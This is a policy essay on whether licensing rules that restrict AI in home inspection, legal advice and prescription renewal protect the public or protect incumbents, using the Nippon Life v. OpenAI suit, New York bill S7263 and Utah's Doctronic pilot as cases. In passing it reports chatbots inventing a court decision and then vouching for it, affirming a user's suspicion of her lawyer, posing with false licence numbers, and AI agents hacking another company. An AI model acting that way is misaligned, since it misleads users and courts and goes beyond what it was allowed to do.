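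Sometimes, though, the supporters of a restriction are selling a real safeguard. In 1955 the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from copying a customer's lenses without a prescription from an optometrist or an eye doctor. The law brought optometrists business, but an eye examination can also reveal a disease the customer hasn't noticed. It was enough for the Court that legislators might have believed this. Anyone judging the law on its merits would want to know what the examinations cost and how many diseases they found.

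### 7. The rule has review dates, and its backers respond to evidence

AI systems change quickly, so a restriction that is reasonable for one version may be pointless for the next. A review date forces somebody to check whether it still makes sense. The backers' reaction to new evidence is also revealing, because people worried about safety should welcome a good test result.

The FTC's funeral rule is an example of a responsive rule. The agency required funeral homes to publish itemized prices, and many customers then bought cheaper caskets elsewhere. Funeral homes began charging these customers large "casket-handling" fees, so the FTC banned the fees in 1994. In 2008 it considered extending the rule to independent sellers but decided against it for lack of evidence.

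A review date does not guarantee a real review. Many states require periodic reviews of their licensing boards, but Slivinski describes these as mostly rubber stamps that may involve little more than a quick look at the accounts. A review is more useful if the law specifies in advance who will collect the figures and what result would end the rule.

### 8. Some backers hold an against-interest position

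Support from people who will lose money from a rule is better evidence of danger than support from people who will gain. An admission that hurts a witness's own side can be similarly useful evidence. In the Oklahoma case, the funeral board's lawyers pointed out that the casket sellers' own expert witness conceded that the law gave consumers some protection.

It is easy to misjudge whether someone is acting against their own financial interest. One of the people suing Oklahoma had been a licensed funeral director for more than twenty years, but his licence came from Tennessee, so Oklahoma's rule shut him out like anyone else instead of protecting him. The absence of people who back a position against their own interest doesn't prove much either, since few people will support something that loses them money.

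### An invented bill on home inspections

In an imaginary state, home buyers can pay a licensed inspector $450 to examine a house, or they can photograph it and get a report from an AI system for $60. The inspectors' association backs a bill under which only a licensed inspector who has visited the house may sell a report on it.

The association publishes a list of 40 houses where the AI system missed a serious defect. It gives no figures for inspectors, so a university tests both on the same houses. Inspectors miss 5% of gas leaks, because they carry detectors, while the AI system misses 60%, because gas doesn't show in photographs. For other serious defects, inspectors miss 15% and the AI system misses 12%.

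A legislator then drafts a narrower bill requiring a gas test, which costs $40, before any house is sold.

| Feature | The association's bill | The gas-test bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Every defect, including worn carpets | Gas leaks |
| 2. Human comparator | None | The university's test |
| 3. Route to approval | None | Any device that finds 95% of leaks in test houses |
| 4. Milder means | Not discussed | Sponsor tried a warning notice, which buyers ignored |
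| 5. Who runs it | A board with five inspectors among its seven members | The state fire marshal |
| 6. Who gets paid or exempted | Inspectors get paid, and current ones skip the new exam | Any trained technician gets paid, with no exemptions |
| 7. Review and evidence | No review, and the association quotes only the gas results | Ends after four years unless the leak figures justify renewal |
| 8. Against-interest backers | None | Estate agents, who lose some sales to the delay |

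The association's bill does badly on all eight features, but rejecting it and doing nothing would be a mistake. Suppose 20,000 buyers a year rely on the AI system and 1% of their houses have a gas leak. The system would miss 120 of the 200 leaks. Requiring all these buyers to hire an inspector instead would reduce the number of missed leaks to 10, at an extra cost of $7.8 million a year. The gas test would achieve the same reduction for $800,000 a year, assuming the technicians' detectors work as well as the inspectors'. Buyers would also keep an AI system that is slightly better than inspectors at finding everything else.

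The difference may be larger in practice, because some buyers who can't afford $450 would skip the inspection altogether.

### Drafting that imitates the features

The association could have a lawyer redraft the bill and try again. The new bill might open with a paragraph about gas explosions and cite the university's test. It might let an AI company apply for approval once licensed inspectors had checked its reports on 10,000 houses, which would cost $4.5 million at $450 a house. The inspectors' board would judge the results and review the law every five years. A hurried reader could conclude that the bill meets most of the eight criteria, even though the AI system would probably never reach the market.

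Checking how a rule works in practice is the best defence against mistaking rent extraction for protection. A legislator can ask how many products have passed, who paid whom, and what result would make the backers give up the rule. If the rule is new, the legislator can ask the backers to predict the answers and write the predictions down.

The features also shouldn't count equally. The first four bear most directly on how much harm a rule prevents and the burden it imposes. The fifth and eighth mainly show how far to trust the people involved. If a rule has a narrow scope, a fair comparison and a test that good products pass, it is probably a good rule even if everyone who backed it will make money from it.

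For the same reason, the features are a better guide to the rule than to anyone's motives. Boggs inferred from Tennessee's law that the legislature wanted to protect funeral directors, which is easy to believe because legislators had deliberately added caskets to an older law. But a legislature can also write a badly fitting rule because it is in a hurry or copies a neighbouring state's law. Courts can also uphold a rule that has mixed motives. Higginbotham recalled that the same appeals court had upheld a Houston taxi permit scheme that disadvantaged small companies. The court accepted that protectionism might have partly motivated the scheme, but the city also had a legitimate interest in full-service taxis.

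### When a ban is justified

A ban with no route to approval lacks the third feature by definition. It can still be the right policy if the harm would be grave and nobody has a valid test.

Suppose a company offers an AI system to control the floodgates of a dam above a town. The state will accept no more than one disastrous mistake in a million decisions. To be about 95% confident that the system meets this limit, the dam's owner would need a run of about three million decisions without a disaster. Those decisions would have to include the rare storms in which a mistake is most likely, and there may have been only two such storms since the dam opened. Engineers could simulate more, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

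If human gate operators cost $2 million a year more than the AI system and a flood would do $5 billion of damage, a ban is worth having as long as it lowers the yearly chance of a flood by more than one in 2,500. Nobody can show whether it does, but lifting a ban is easier than rebuilding the town.

Any profession can claim that its work is too dangerous to test AI on, but this is plainly untrue of most home inspections, haircuts and casket sales. The claim is easier to believe if a single failure could hurt many people at once and nobody could reverse the damage. It is also easier to believe if the ban's backers can describe a test that would satisfy them, are willing to help pay for it, and would be bound by the ban themselves. If a power company called for a ban on AI floodgate control while using its own AI system at another dam, its safety claim would be harder to believe.

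## Lawyers and AI legal help

In most legal work, a regulator can test an AI system's answers, and an appeal can undo some of the mistakes. American states nevertheless reserve most of this work for licensed lawyers.

### How the reserve grew

Many American states once let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Stricter states worried mainly about unqualified people representing others in court. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because the person who signed it for the plaintiff had no licence. The court wanted to protect litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders".

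In the late 1800s companies began doing legal paperwork without lawyers, and they threatened lawyers' business much more than the occasional person posing as a lawyer did. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917. The profession's campaign against outsiders was most successful between 1920 and 1960, according to *The Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2018). By 1933 the Illinois Supreme Court's definition of legal practice included preparing legal documents of all kinds and "all advice to clients" on matters connected with the law, so a rule that had once applied to courtrooms now covered advice about a lease. People may still represent themselves, but a friend who drafts their court papers is breaking the law.

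Deborah Rhode, a law professor at Stanford, spent decades studying whom these rules protect. In the mid-1970s she was an intern at a legal aid office in New Haven that had so many divorce cases that it accepted new ones only one day a month. Private lawyers charged the equivalent of $2,000 to $3,000 for an uncontested divorce, which meant completing three forms and attending a hearing (Rhode and Ricca 2014, *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*). Rhode (2017) writes that virtually all the court decisions stopping nonlawyers from helping relied on claims about harm to customers, and that none offered evidence of a significant injury.

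Deborah Rhode's 1981 national study of how bans on unauthorized legal practice were enforced found that only about 2% of inquiries, investigations and complaints both came from a customer and involved a specific injury. This doesn't prove that injuries were rare, because someone who loses a case through bad advice may never find out why. But if lawyers want to keep legal work reserved for themselves, they ought to be able to find some people who were harmed.

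Human nonlawyers, like AI, have trouble getting permission to provide legal help. According to *Unauthorized Practice* (2026), Texas came close to letting paraprofessionals represent poor people in some matters, through an effort the state's Supreme Court began in 2022.

### An insurer sues OpenAI

The best-known attempt to apply these laws to a chatbot comes from an insurer. In January 2024 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America settled a lawsuit brought by Graciela Dela Torre, whose disability benefits it had stopped. Nippon paid her, she gave up any further claims, and the court dismissed the case permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her she couldn't.

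The rest of the story comes from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's (2026) complaint against OpenAI, so it is one side's account. Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT's answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. The judge refused to reopen the case about three weeks after she first asked, ruling that second thoughts about a settlement were not a valid reason.

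She then added Nippon to another lawsuit, in which the company counts 44 motions and similar filings, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One of those requests cited a 2013 decision that Nippon says does not exist. When someone later asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with the decision, it answered yes and gave a summary.

Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. According to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*, Nippon also wants a permanent injunction to stop ChatGPT from giving individuals legal advice.

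In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the product. OpenAI called ChatGPT a tool that "advances access to justice" and denied that it could have the knowledge or intent that Nippon alleges.

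Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to say that its AI helps people while denying that it intends anything. That's a little unfair, because a book of legal forms can also help people without intending anything. But a book can't read a letter from your lawyer and tell you that he is manipulating you. Nippon answers that a company is responsible for its tools. It also points out that OpenAI called its AI agents "hyperfocused" on a goal when describing an incident in which they hacked another company. The case was still pending in October 2026.

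Nippon is a third party that had to pay lawyers to answer filings it had no part in creating, and harm to third parties is one of the better reasons for regulation. It doesn't sell legal advice, so it isn't an incumbent in that market, and it isn't a client whom ChatGPT misled. But it has a financial stake in whether claimants get legal help, because an injunction would save insurers more money if it stopped good claims as well as groundless ones.

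### Posing as a lawyer and answering a question

New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263, a bill on AI chatbots, in April 2025. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) says that chatbots have given users false medical licence numbers. She says that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice would face criminal charges, and she wants the same standard for chatbots. Under her bill, she says, people could still ask questions and get general advice, provided the chatbot didn't present itself as a licensed professional.

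The text before the Senate when she wrote this went much further. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that this version barred chatbots from giving any "substantive" response or advice that would be unauthorized practice if it came from a human. People could sue for their losses, and a company could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) agreed that a chatbot with a made-up bar number was a real problem but objected that the bill reached far beyond it.

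Senators rewrote the bill on 26 May 2026. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), bars operators from knowingly letting their chatbots impersonate "an actual or fictitious practitioner" of law or the other professions covered. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator isn't liable if a user deliberately bypasses its safeguards.

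Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may change the locks.

| What the chatbot does | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is an AI and gets the law right | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Says it is an AI and gets the law wrong | Probably forbidden, and she can sue for her losses | Allowed |
| Says it is a lawyer and gets the law right | Forbidden | Forbidden |
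| Says it is a lawyer and gets the law wrong | Forbidden, and she can sue for her losses | Forbidden, but only the attorney general can sue under the bill |

The original text treated legal advice as licensed work and gave software no way to get the licence. The amended text is closer to certification, because it protects only the title. This change removes most of the restriction's harm to the public, because a chatbot is just as useful when it doesn't claim to be a lawyer.

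The amended text also has weaknesses. It doesn't cover chatbots that give terrible advice without posing as professionals, so people harmed by that advice would have to rely on other laws. Gonzalez had said that people should be able to seek damages when a chatbot posed as a professional, but the amendment removed that right from the bill. Courts might also struggle to decide whether it counts as impersonation when a company advertises an "AI lawyer" that discloses it is software.

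### Who wanted which version

Critics had some reason to call the bill protectionist. It belonged to a package that Gonzalez said addressed an "urgent need to protect the workforce", according to Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026). A co-sponsor warned that AI could wipe out whole job sectors, and the head of the state's largest union federation backed the package. Artificial Lawyer's *New York's Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism* (2026) made a similar complaint from within the legal technology business.

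But it is hard to blame the bill on lawyers. The first version, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), singled out medical and psychological advice and didn't mention the practice of law. The Senate bill introduced a month later added lawyers, but its sponsor's memo still relied on psychologists' warnings about chatbots acting as therapists.

A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill in January 2026, but its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) warned that covering so many professions at once could discourage legitimate uses of AI. The committee wanted lawmakers to consider one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and noted that other states had often begun with mental health. A profession trying to protect its own work would be unlikely to suggest starting with another's. The committee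 spoke only for itself, not for the whole association.

Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and they exaggerated too. CTA, a trade group for more than 1,200 technology companies, objected in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) that people could sue without having to demonstrate actual harm. But the bill allowed private lawsuits for actual damages, so someone who had lost nothing would have had little to collect.

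The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) made a better argument, that the bill's wording didn't match its sponsor's description. On 28 April the council asked for a ban limited to impersonation, and four weeks later the Senate adopted one. The council didn't get everything it wanted, because telling users they are talking to an AI is still no defence.

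The change could be a small example of industry weakening a rule, but Sateesh Nori wanted much the same thing. He spent 20 years as an advocate in New York City's housing court and helped build Roxanne AI, a chatbot that gives tenants legal guidance. In City Limits, he argued that the original bill would make such tools illegal, and that well-funded companies selling AI to law firms would cope but non-profits would not. The wording supports him, because both versions exempt a developer that only licenses its technology to others. A charity that built its chatbot on a large company's model would therefore carry the liability itself.

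The bill went back to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). New York enacted a different chatbot law in October, which restricts how companion chatbots treat children, according to Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

### When the alternative is no lawyer

Dela Torre's lawyer gave correct advice. The case for a ban would be fairly strong if everyone who asked ChatGPT a legal question had a lawyer like that, but Nori says that more than 2 million New Yorkers a year go to civil court without one. In *New York's AI "professional advice" bill would hurt the people*, abio writes that 98% of New York tenants facing eviction in 2010 had no lawyer. That figure is old, and New York City has since begun paying for lawyers for many poor tenants, but a great many people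 still have no lawyer.

Suppose 1,000 tenants each have a good defence against eviction, and only 100 of them can get a lawyer. People with a lawyer lose 5% of these cases, people who rely on a chatbot lose 20%, and people with no help lose half, mostly because they miss a deadline or don't know they have a defence. If chatbots are legal, 40 of the 100 tenants who could get a lawyer use a chatbot instead.

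| | Chatbots allowed | Chatbots banned |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants with a lawyer | 60, of whom 3 lose | 100, of whom 5 lose |
| Tenants with a chatbot | 940, of whom 188 lose | None |
| Tenants with no help | None | 900, of whom 450 lose |
| Total who wrongly lose their homes | 191 | 455 |

In this example, the ban saves the homes of six people who would have been better off with a lawyer, but causes 270 others to lose theirs. The chatbot is four times as likely as a lawyer to lose a case, so a study comparing only those two would make the ban look sensible. The result would reverse if chatbots were worse than no help at all, which is possible for people like Dela Torre whose best option is to do nothing.

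Accuracy tests are encouraging, but they don't settle whether people are better off with AI legal help than with none. In a study published in 2025, a Stanford team reported that AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, tested in 2024, gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that four AI products, including ChatGPT, had each outscored lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The models have improved since both tests. But a frightened tenant may leave out a crucial fact that a well-written research question would include. A better test would give real tenants either a chatbot or nothing and count how many in each group kept their homes.

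Invented citations are a problem, but barring the public from using chatbots wouldn't stop them. Nippon's complaint cites two earlier cases to show that ChatGPT makes up decisions, and in both, a licensed lawyer filed the fake citation. Inventing citations is also one of the easier mistakes to prevent, because software can check whether a decision exists before citing it.

Groundless lawsuits are harder to deal with because the other side bears the cost. Writing a motion used to take enough time or money to deter many people, but with AI it no longer does. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns companies to expect more frivolous and defective suits. Two studies that Kalish mentions found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

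The 18% figure counts a tenant with an excellent defence as well as a litigant with a grudge, so it shows how widely people use AI but doesn't measure how often they misuse it. Detection software also makes mistakes. Researchers could learn more by checking whether judges throw out AI-written filings more often than other filings by people without lawyers.

Judges can already punish people who abuse the courts or require them to get permission before filing again. These powers work less well against someone with no money and plenty of free time, which is the best argument for making the AI company pay something.

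### What bar associations ask of their own members

Lawyers' organizations have also adopted rules that cost lawyers money. In October 2026 the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The association told lawyers not to bill clients for time AI saved them or time spent learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and AI cuts a ten-hour job to two hours, the bill falls from $4,000 to $800.

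This position goes against lawyers' interests only to some extent. Charging for eight hours that nobody worked would be fraud with or without AI, so the association could hardly have said anything else, and lawyers can keep much of the saving by switching to fixed fees. The guidance is better evidence that the bar cares about honest billing than that AI is dangerous or safe.

Under a proposed Florida Bar opinion, lawyers should never use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to take depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that needs a lawyer's own judgement. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that a committee would vote on the proposal in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring. Part of the proposal plainly protects clients. For example,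 lawyers should tell clients when they are talking to an AI program and warn them that their own chats with one may not be confidential in court.

The ban on negotiating is more doubtful. Although it restricts lawyers themselves, it may still benefit them as a group, because a profession can gain from a rule that stops its members from competing too hard with each other. If agents could negotiate, one lawyer might handle the work of five, and the other four would lose that work. It would help to know whether agents get worse settlements than lawyers do, but a rule that agents may "never" negotiate makes that impossible to find out.

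A New York City Bar committee took a similar position in August, concluding that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. But when someone has no lawyer, AI isn't replacing a professional's judgment.

Other authorities have opened the market a little. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court set up a regulatory sandbox that lets companies that aren't law firms offer legal help under supervision. This is separate from the state's later sandbox for AI. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Its system can't suggest case law, which removes the main risk of invented citations, and the client has to approve each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for the work.

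England and Wales also reserve much less legal work for lawyers than American states do. Conducting litigation requires authorization, but except in areas such as immigration, anyone may give ordinary legal advice. If Americans are right that the public can't safely get legal advice from anyone but a lawyer, they should be able to point to a great deal of harm there.

### The rules against the eight features

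| Feature | Original S7263 | Amended S7263 | The injunction Nippon wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Substantive advice in more than a dozen professions | Posing as a licensed professional | All legal advice from ChatGPT to individuals |
| 2. Human comparator | None | Hardly needed, since a false licence misleads people either way | One client whose lawyer was right |
| 3. Route to approval | None | Not needed for honest chatbots | None |
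| 4. Milder means | Ignored the option of banning only impersonation | Is the milder option | Damages, or limits on the person filing |
| 5. Who enforces it | Anyone claiming a loss | The attorney general | A federal judge |
| 6. Who gets paid | Licensed professionals, and lawyers who bring the suits | Nobody obvious | Lawyers, and insurers who face fewer claims |
| 7. Review date | None | None | None, since it would be permanent |
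| 8. Against-interest backers | None obvious | Business groups, though they wanted to avoid something worse | None |

The amended bill does best by far, although it should have a review date. It also requires every chatbot to display a notice at least as large as the biggest text on the website. The bar association's own committee had called this requirement impracticable. It is silly, but it won't protect many lawyers from competition.

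The original bill and the injunction do worst on the third feature. Nippon notes in its complaint that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, well above the pass mark, but that no state has admitted it to practise law. The exam may be a poor test of whether a chatbot can help a tenant. If it is, the profession should propose a better one, because most new lawyers have to pass this exam.

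Nippon's losses could justify a much narrower rule than the one it wants. A law could require AI companies to check every citation against a database of real decisions, and to pay some of the other side's legal costs when they fail to. It could also require chatbots to warn users who mention a signed settlement that suing again may break it. Dela Torre might have ignored the warning, as she ignored her lawyer, but a chatbot could still answer the tenant whose locks were changed.

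## Doctors, therapists and medical AI

Doctors have a better argument than lawyers for keeping AI out of their work, because medical mistakes can be fatal, whereas an appeal can undo some legal mistakes. But doctors also have a long record of trying to stop other people from doing that work.

### What the American Medical Association asks for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization in the United States, decided much of its position on AI at its annual meeting in June 2026. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports that delegates told the AMA's leaders to lobby for laws that allow AI tools only "at the direction of the treating physician". Developers would also have to supply auditable data showing that their tools are safe and effective.

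At the same meeting, the AMA addressed health insurers' use of AI to help decide whether to pay for treatment. It opposes letting AI replace a doctor's review of these decisions. It wants insurers to disclose the reasoning and data behind a refusal, and it wants regular audits of the software, including after any significant change to the model.

In August the AMA published a framework on the doctor's role in the age of AI. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, defended the framework by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency room to leave them to a language model. Probably few would, but most medical care doesn't involve chest pain, and what people want in an emergency is weak evidence about who should renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets.

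Two later AMA statements seem to conflict. In October the AMA said that AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. In November it adopted a policy summed up by the title of an article on its website, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

These can be reconciled. A state could let an AI system do one task without making it a physician, just as pharmacists give vaccinations without being doctors. The AMA has also called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, so a company could submit its evidence to the FDA. But unless the AMA drops its demand from June, even a system that passed every test could work only under a doctor's direction.

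### Which demands would pay doctors

For decades the AMA has fought bills that would let nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others provide more care without a doctor. Since 2006 it has run the Scope of Practice Partnership, a coalition of medical societies that funds these fights. It now describes software in the same terms. The AMA (2026) listed resolutions for its June meeting that included "Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice" and "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence". According to the AMA's *Reference Committee B (A-26)*, one committee handled both AI in insurance decisions and a proposal about specialists who delegate nursing-home visits to non-physicians.

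Because the AMA objects to nearly every newcomer, its objection to AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

Its demands on AI differ in how well an income motive explains them.

| The AMA's demand | Would a doctor who cared only about income want it? | Would a patient who cared only about safety want it? |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor directs every clinical AI tool | Yes | For some tools |
| No physician's licence for AI | Yes | Only if AI can't earn approval safely |
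| Auditable safety data | Perhaps, since it delays rivals, but good results would help them | Yes |
| FDA oversight based on risk | Perhaps, for the same reason | Yes |
| Clear rules on liability | Yes, if AI companies end up paying more and doctors less | Yes |
| Doctors review insurers' AI refusals | Yes, because refusals cost doctors fees | Usually |

The AMA's stand against insurers is its most popular demand and looks the most selfless, but it is also almost exactly what you would expect from doctors protecting their income. That doesn't make it wrong, since a patient refused a necessary operation has the same complaint as the surgeon who isn't paid for it, and the insurer has a financial interest too. The problem is unnecessary treatment, which the surgeon is also paid for and everyone else's premiums cover.

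A desire to protect income explains the demand for data less well than it explains the other demands. A group that only wanted to keep AI out would be taking a risk by asking for evidence that might let it in, unless the group expected that no evidence would ever be enough.

Money is an unlikely reason for doctors to oppose AI prescription renewals, because many renewals earn them nothing. Doctors are paid for appointments, but often not for answering a pharmacy's request between appointments. An AI system that handled renewals would take appointments away from some doctors but relieve others of a chore. In 2024 the AMA itself ran an article headed "Physicians can save 2 hours a day with annual prescription refills".

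The article also weakens the safety argument. The AMA has warned, in response to Utah's AI scheme, that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", and the state's medical board said that each refill requires reassessment. But a doctor who follows the AMA's advice and writes a prescription for a full year does not reassess the patient until the year is up. Doctronic's system renews for 90 days at most and must ask about side effects every time. It should be compared with how doctors actually handle refills, which sometimes involves very little review.

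### How Utah let Doctronic in

Doctronic and two state agencies signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promised not to enforce its law on unlicensed practice against the AI system's prescription renewals, or against doctors who let their names be used on them. Patients kept their right to sue. The agreement was to last 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either the AI office or Doctronic could end it at any time.

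A patient verifies their identity on a website. The system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about the patient's health, allergies, side effects and other drugs. If nothing looks wrong, it recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The approved list has about 190 drugs, including birth control and psychiatric medicines, but no injections.

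The Utah Department of Commerce set out three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, doctors check soon after prescriptions go out, and Fierce Healthcare reports that they will sample 10% of cases. In phase three, the system works mostly alone, with random checks. The company can move to the next phase only if the results of the current one are good.

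This is a proper route to approval, but the state was careless about who judged the scheme. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that five AI specialists oversaw it, none of them a doctor. State officials say that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. The medical board wasn't consulted, and its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the scheme from the news.

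The board's letter of 20 April is therefore partly a complaint about being ignored, and a fair one. It contained little about Doctronic's system itself. Smith was more specific later, pointing out that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He also said that patients he sees after six months have often changed. His point about ulcers is useful because someone can check whether the system asks about them.

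The state rejected the letter's main demand, to suspend the scheme, but has since given the critics much of what they might reasonably have wanted. It removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list and ordered an outside evaluation. Slides from State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* list an advisory group that includes several doctors and an investor, and include a request for the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. By August the AI office and the board had a joint working group. The letter may still have done patients some good.

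### What the first five months showed

Utah published results from its AI prescribing pilot in May. The figures below are based on TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's account.

| What happened | Out of every 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, but a second would have renewed | 43 |
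| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor was satisfied | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 87 |

The state says the reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. After three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm, and the company had rated the disagreements in its analyses as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst.

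These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The reviewers work for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI system gathered. If it failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about stomach pain, the doctor might miss the problem too. The results also measure how often doctors agreed with the system, not what happened to patients. A better study would follow patients who renewed prescriptions through Doctronic and similar patients who renewed through a clinic, and count how many in each group bled, fell ill or ran out of tablets.

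The sample is also small. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Awesome Capital's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026). Even if all 250 went well, the state could rule out only harm rates above 1.2% for that class, with about 95% confidence. At 100,000 renewals a year, a 1.2% rate would mean 1,200 patients harmed.

Nobody has shown the benefits yet either. Doctronic mainly argues that people die because they go without their medicine, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that the state had no robust evidence of benefits by spring because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. In August, seven months after launch, the scheme was still in phase one.

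### When to stop checking

The 22 renewals that satisfied neither doctor matter most in deciding whether to move to phase three, because nearly all of them would then go to the pharmacy. If a doctor's check costs $8, checking the 720 recommended renewals costs $5,760 and stops 22 doubtful ones. If one in 20 of those would have led to a $10,000 hospital stay, the checks save $11,000 in hospital costs and are worth keeping. If only one in 100 would have, they save $2,200, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Utah's doctors have already reviewed each disagreement and rated its risk, so the state should be able to find out which rate is closer to the truth.

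A law that required a doctor's approval forever would stop anyone from acting on the answer. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, comes close to asking for this. It told the Utah board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. That condition is sensible, and the College describes the studies it wants in some detail. But it adds that the renewals must also have "appropriate physician oversight". Utah's third phase could meet this requirement if random sampling counts as oversight, but if a doctor must review every case, no evidence would be enough to allow autonomous renewals.

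### Who wants AI prescribing

Doctronic has the most obvious interest. It also sells $39 video visits with doctors, so people who come for a refill may also buy a visit. Its founders hope to add weight-loss and diabetes drugs, which are among the most profitable in the world. After the May results, one of them told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That may be right, since the doctors found 87 overcautious referrals in every 1,000 requests, but Doctronic would have a commercial reason to say it even if it were wrong.

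Doctronic's own research helped it get started. A paper whose authors include both founders compared its AI system with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI and the doctors gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. State officials said that this analysis informed their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). But it tested diagnosis, which the Utah system isn't allowed to do, and nobody outside the company had reviewed it. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before launch. He seems right, since Doctronic could have run its system on a few thousand old refill requests without affecting any patients.

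The company has been less open about federal approval. Its executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought permission from the FDA, which regulates medical devices and has not authorized any AI chatbot. They regard their system as practising medicine, which states regulate, rather than as a device.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, wants states to go further than a temporary waiver. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on the institute's template. Joe Lonsdale, the institute's founder, also co-founded the software company Palantir and runs an investment firm with health-care holdings. Adam Meier, the institute's health policy director, attributes resistance to "economic interests" and fears about jobs. He is partly right, but critics could as easily accuse his own side of acting on economic interests.

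Licensing AI is still a reasonable idea, whoever profits. It would replace private deals with a standard that any company could try to meet, though its value depends on what the test requires. Bressman wants AI licences too, but with standards as rigorous as those for doctors. He is a doctor himself, so his support for letting AI qualify is closer to arguing against his own interest. He compares the present situation to American medicine in the early twentieth century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national benchmarks.

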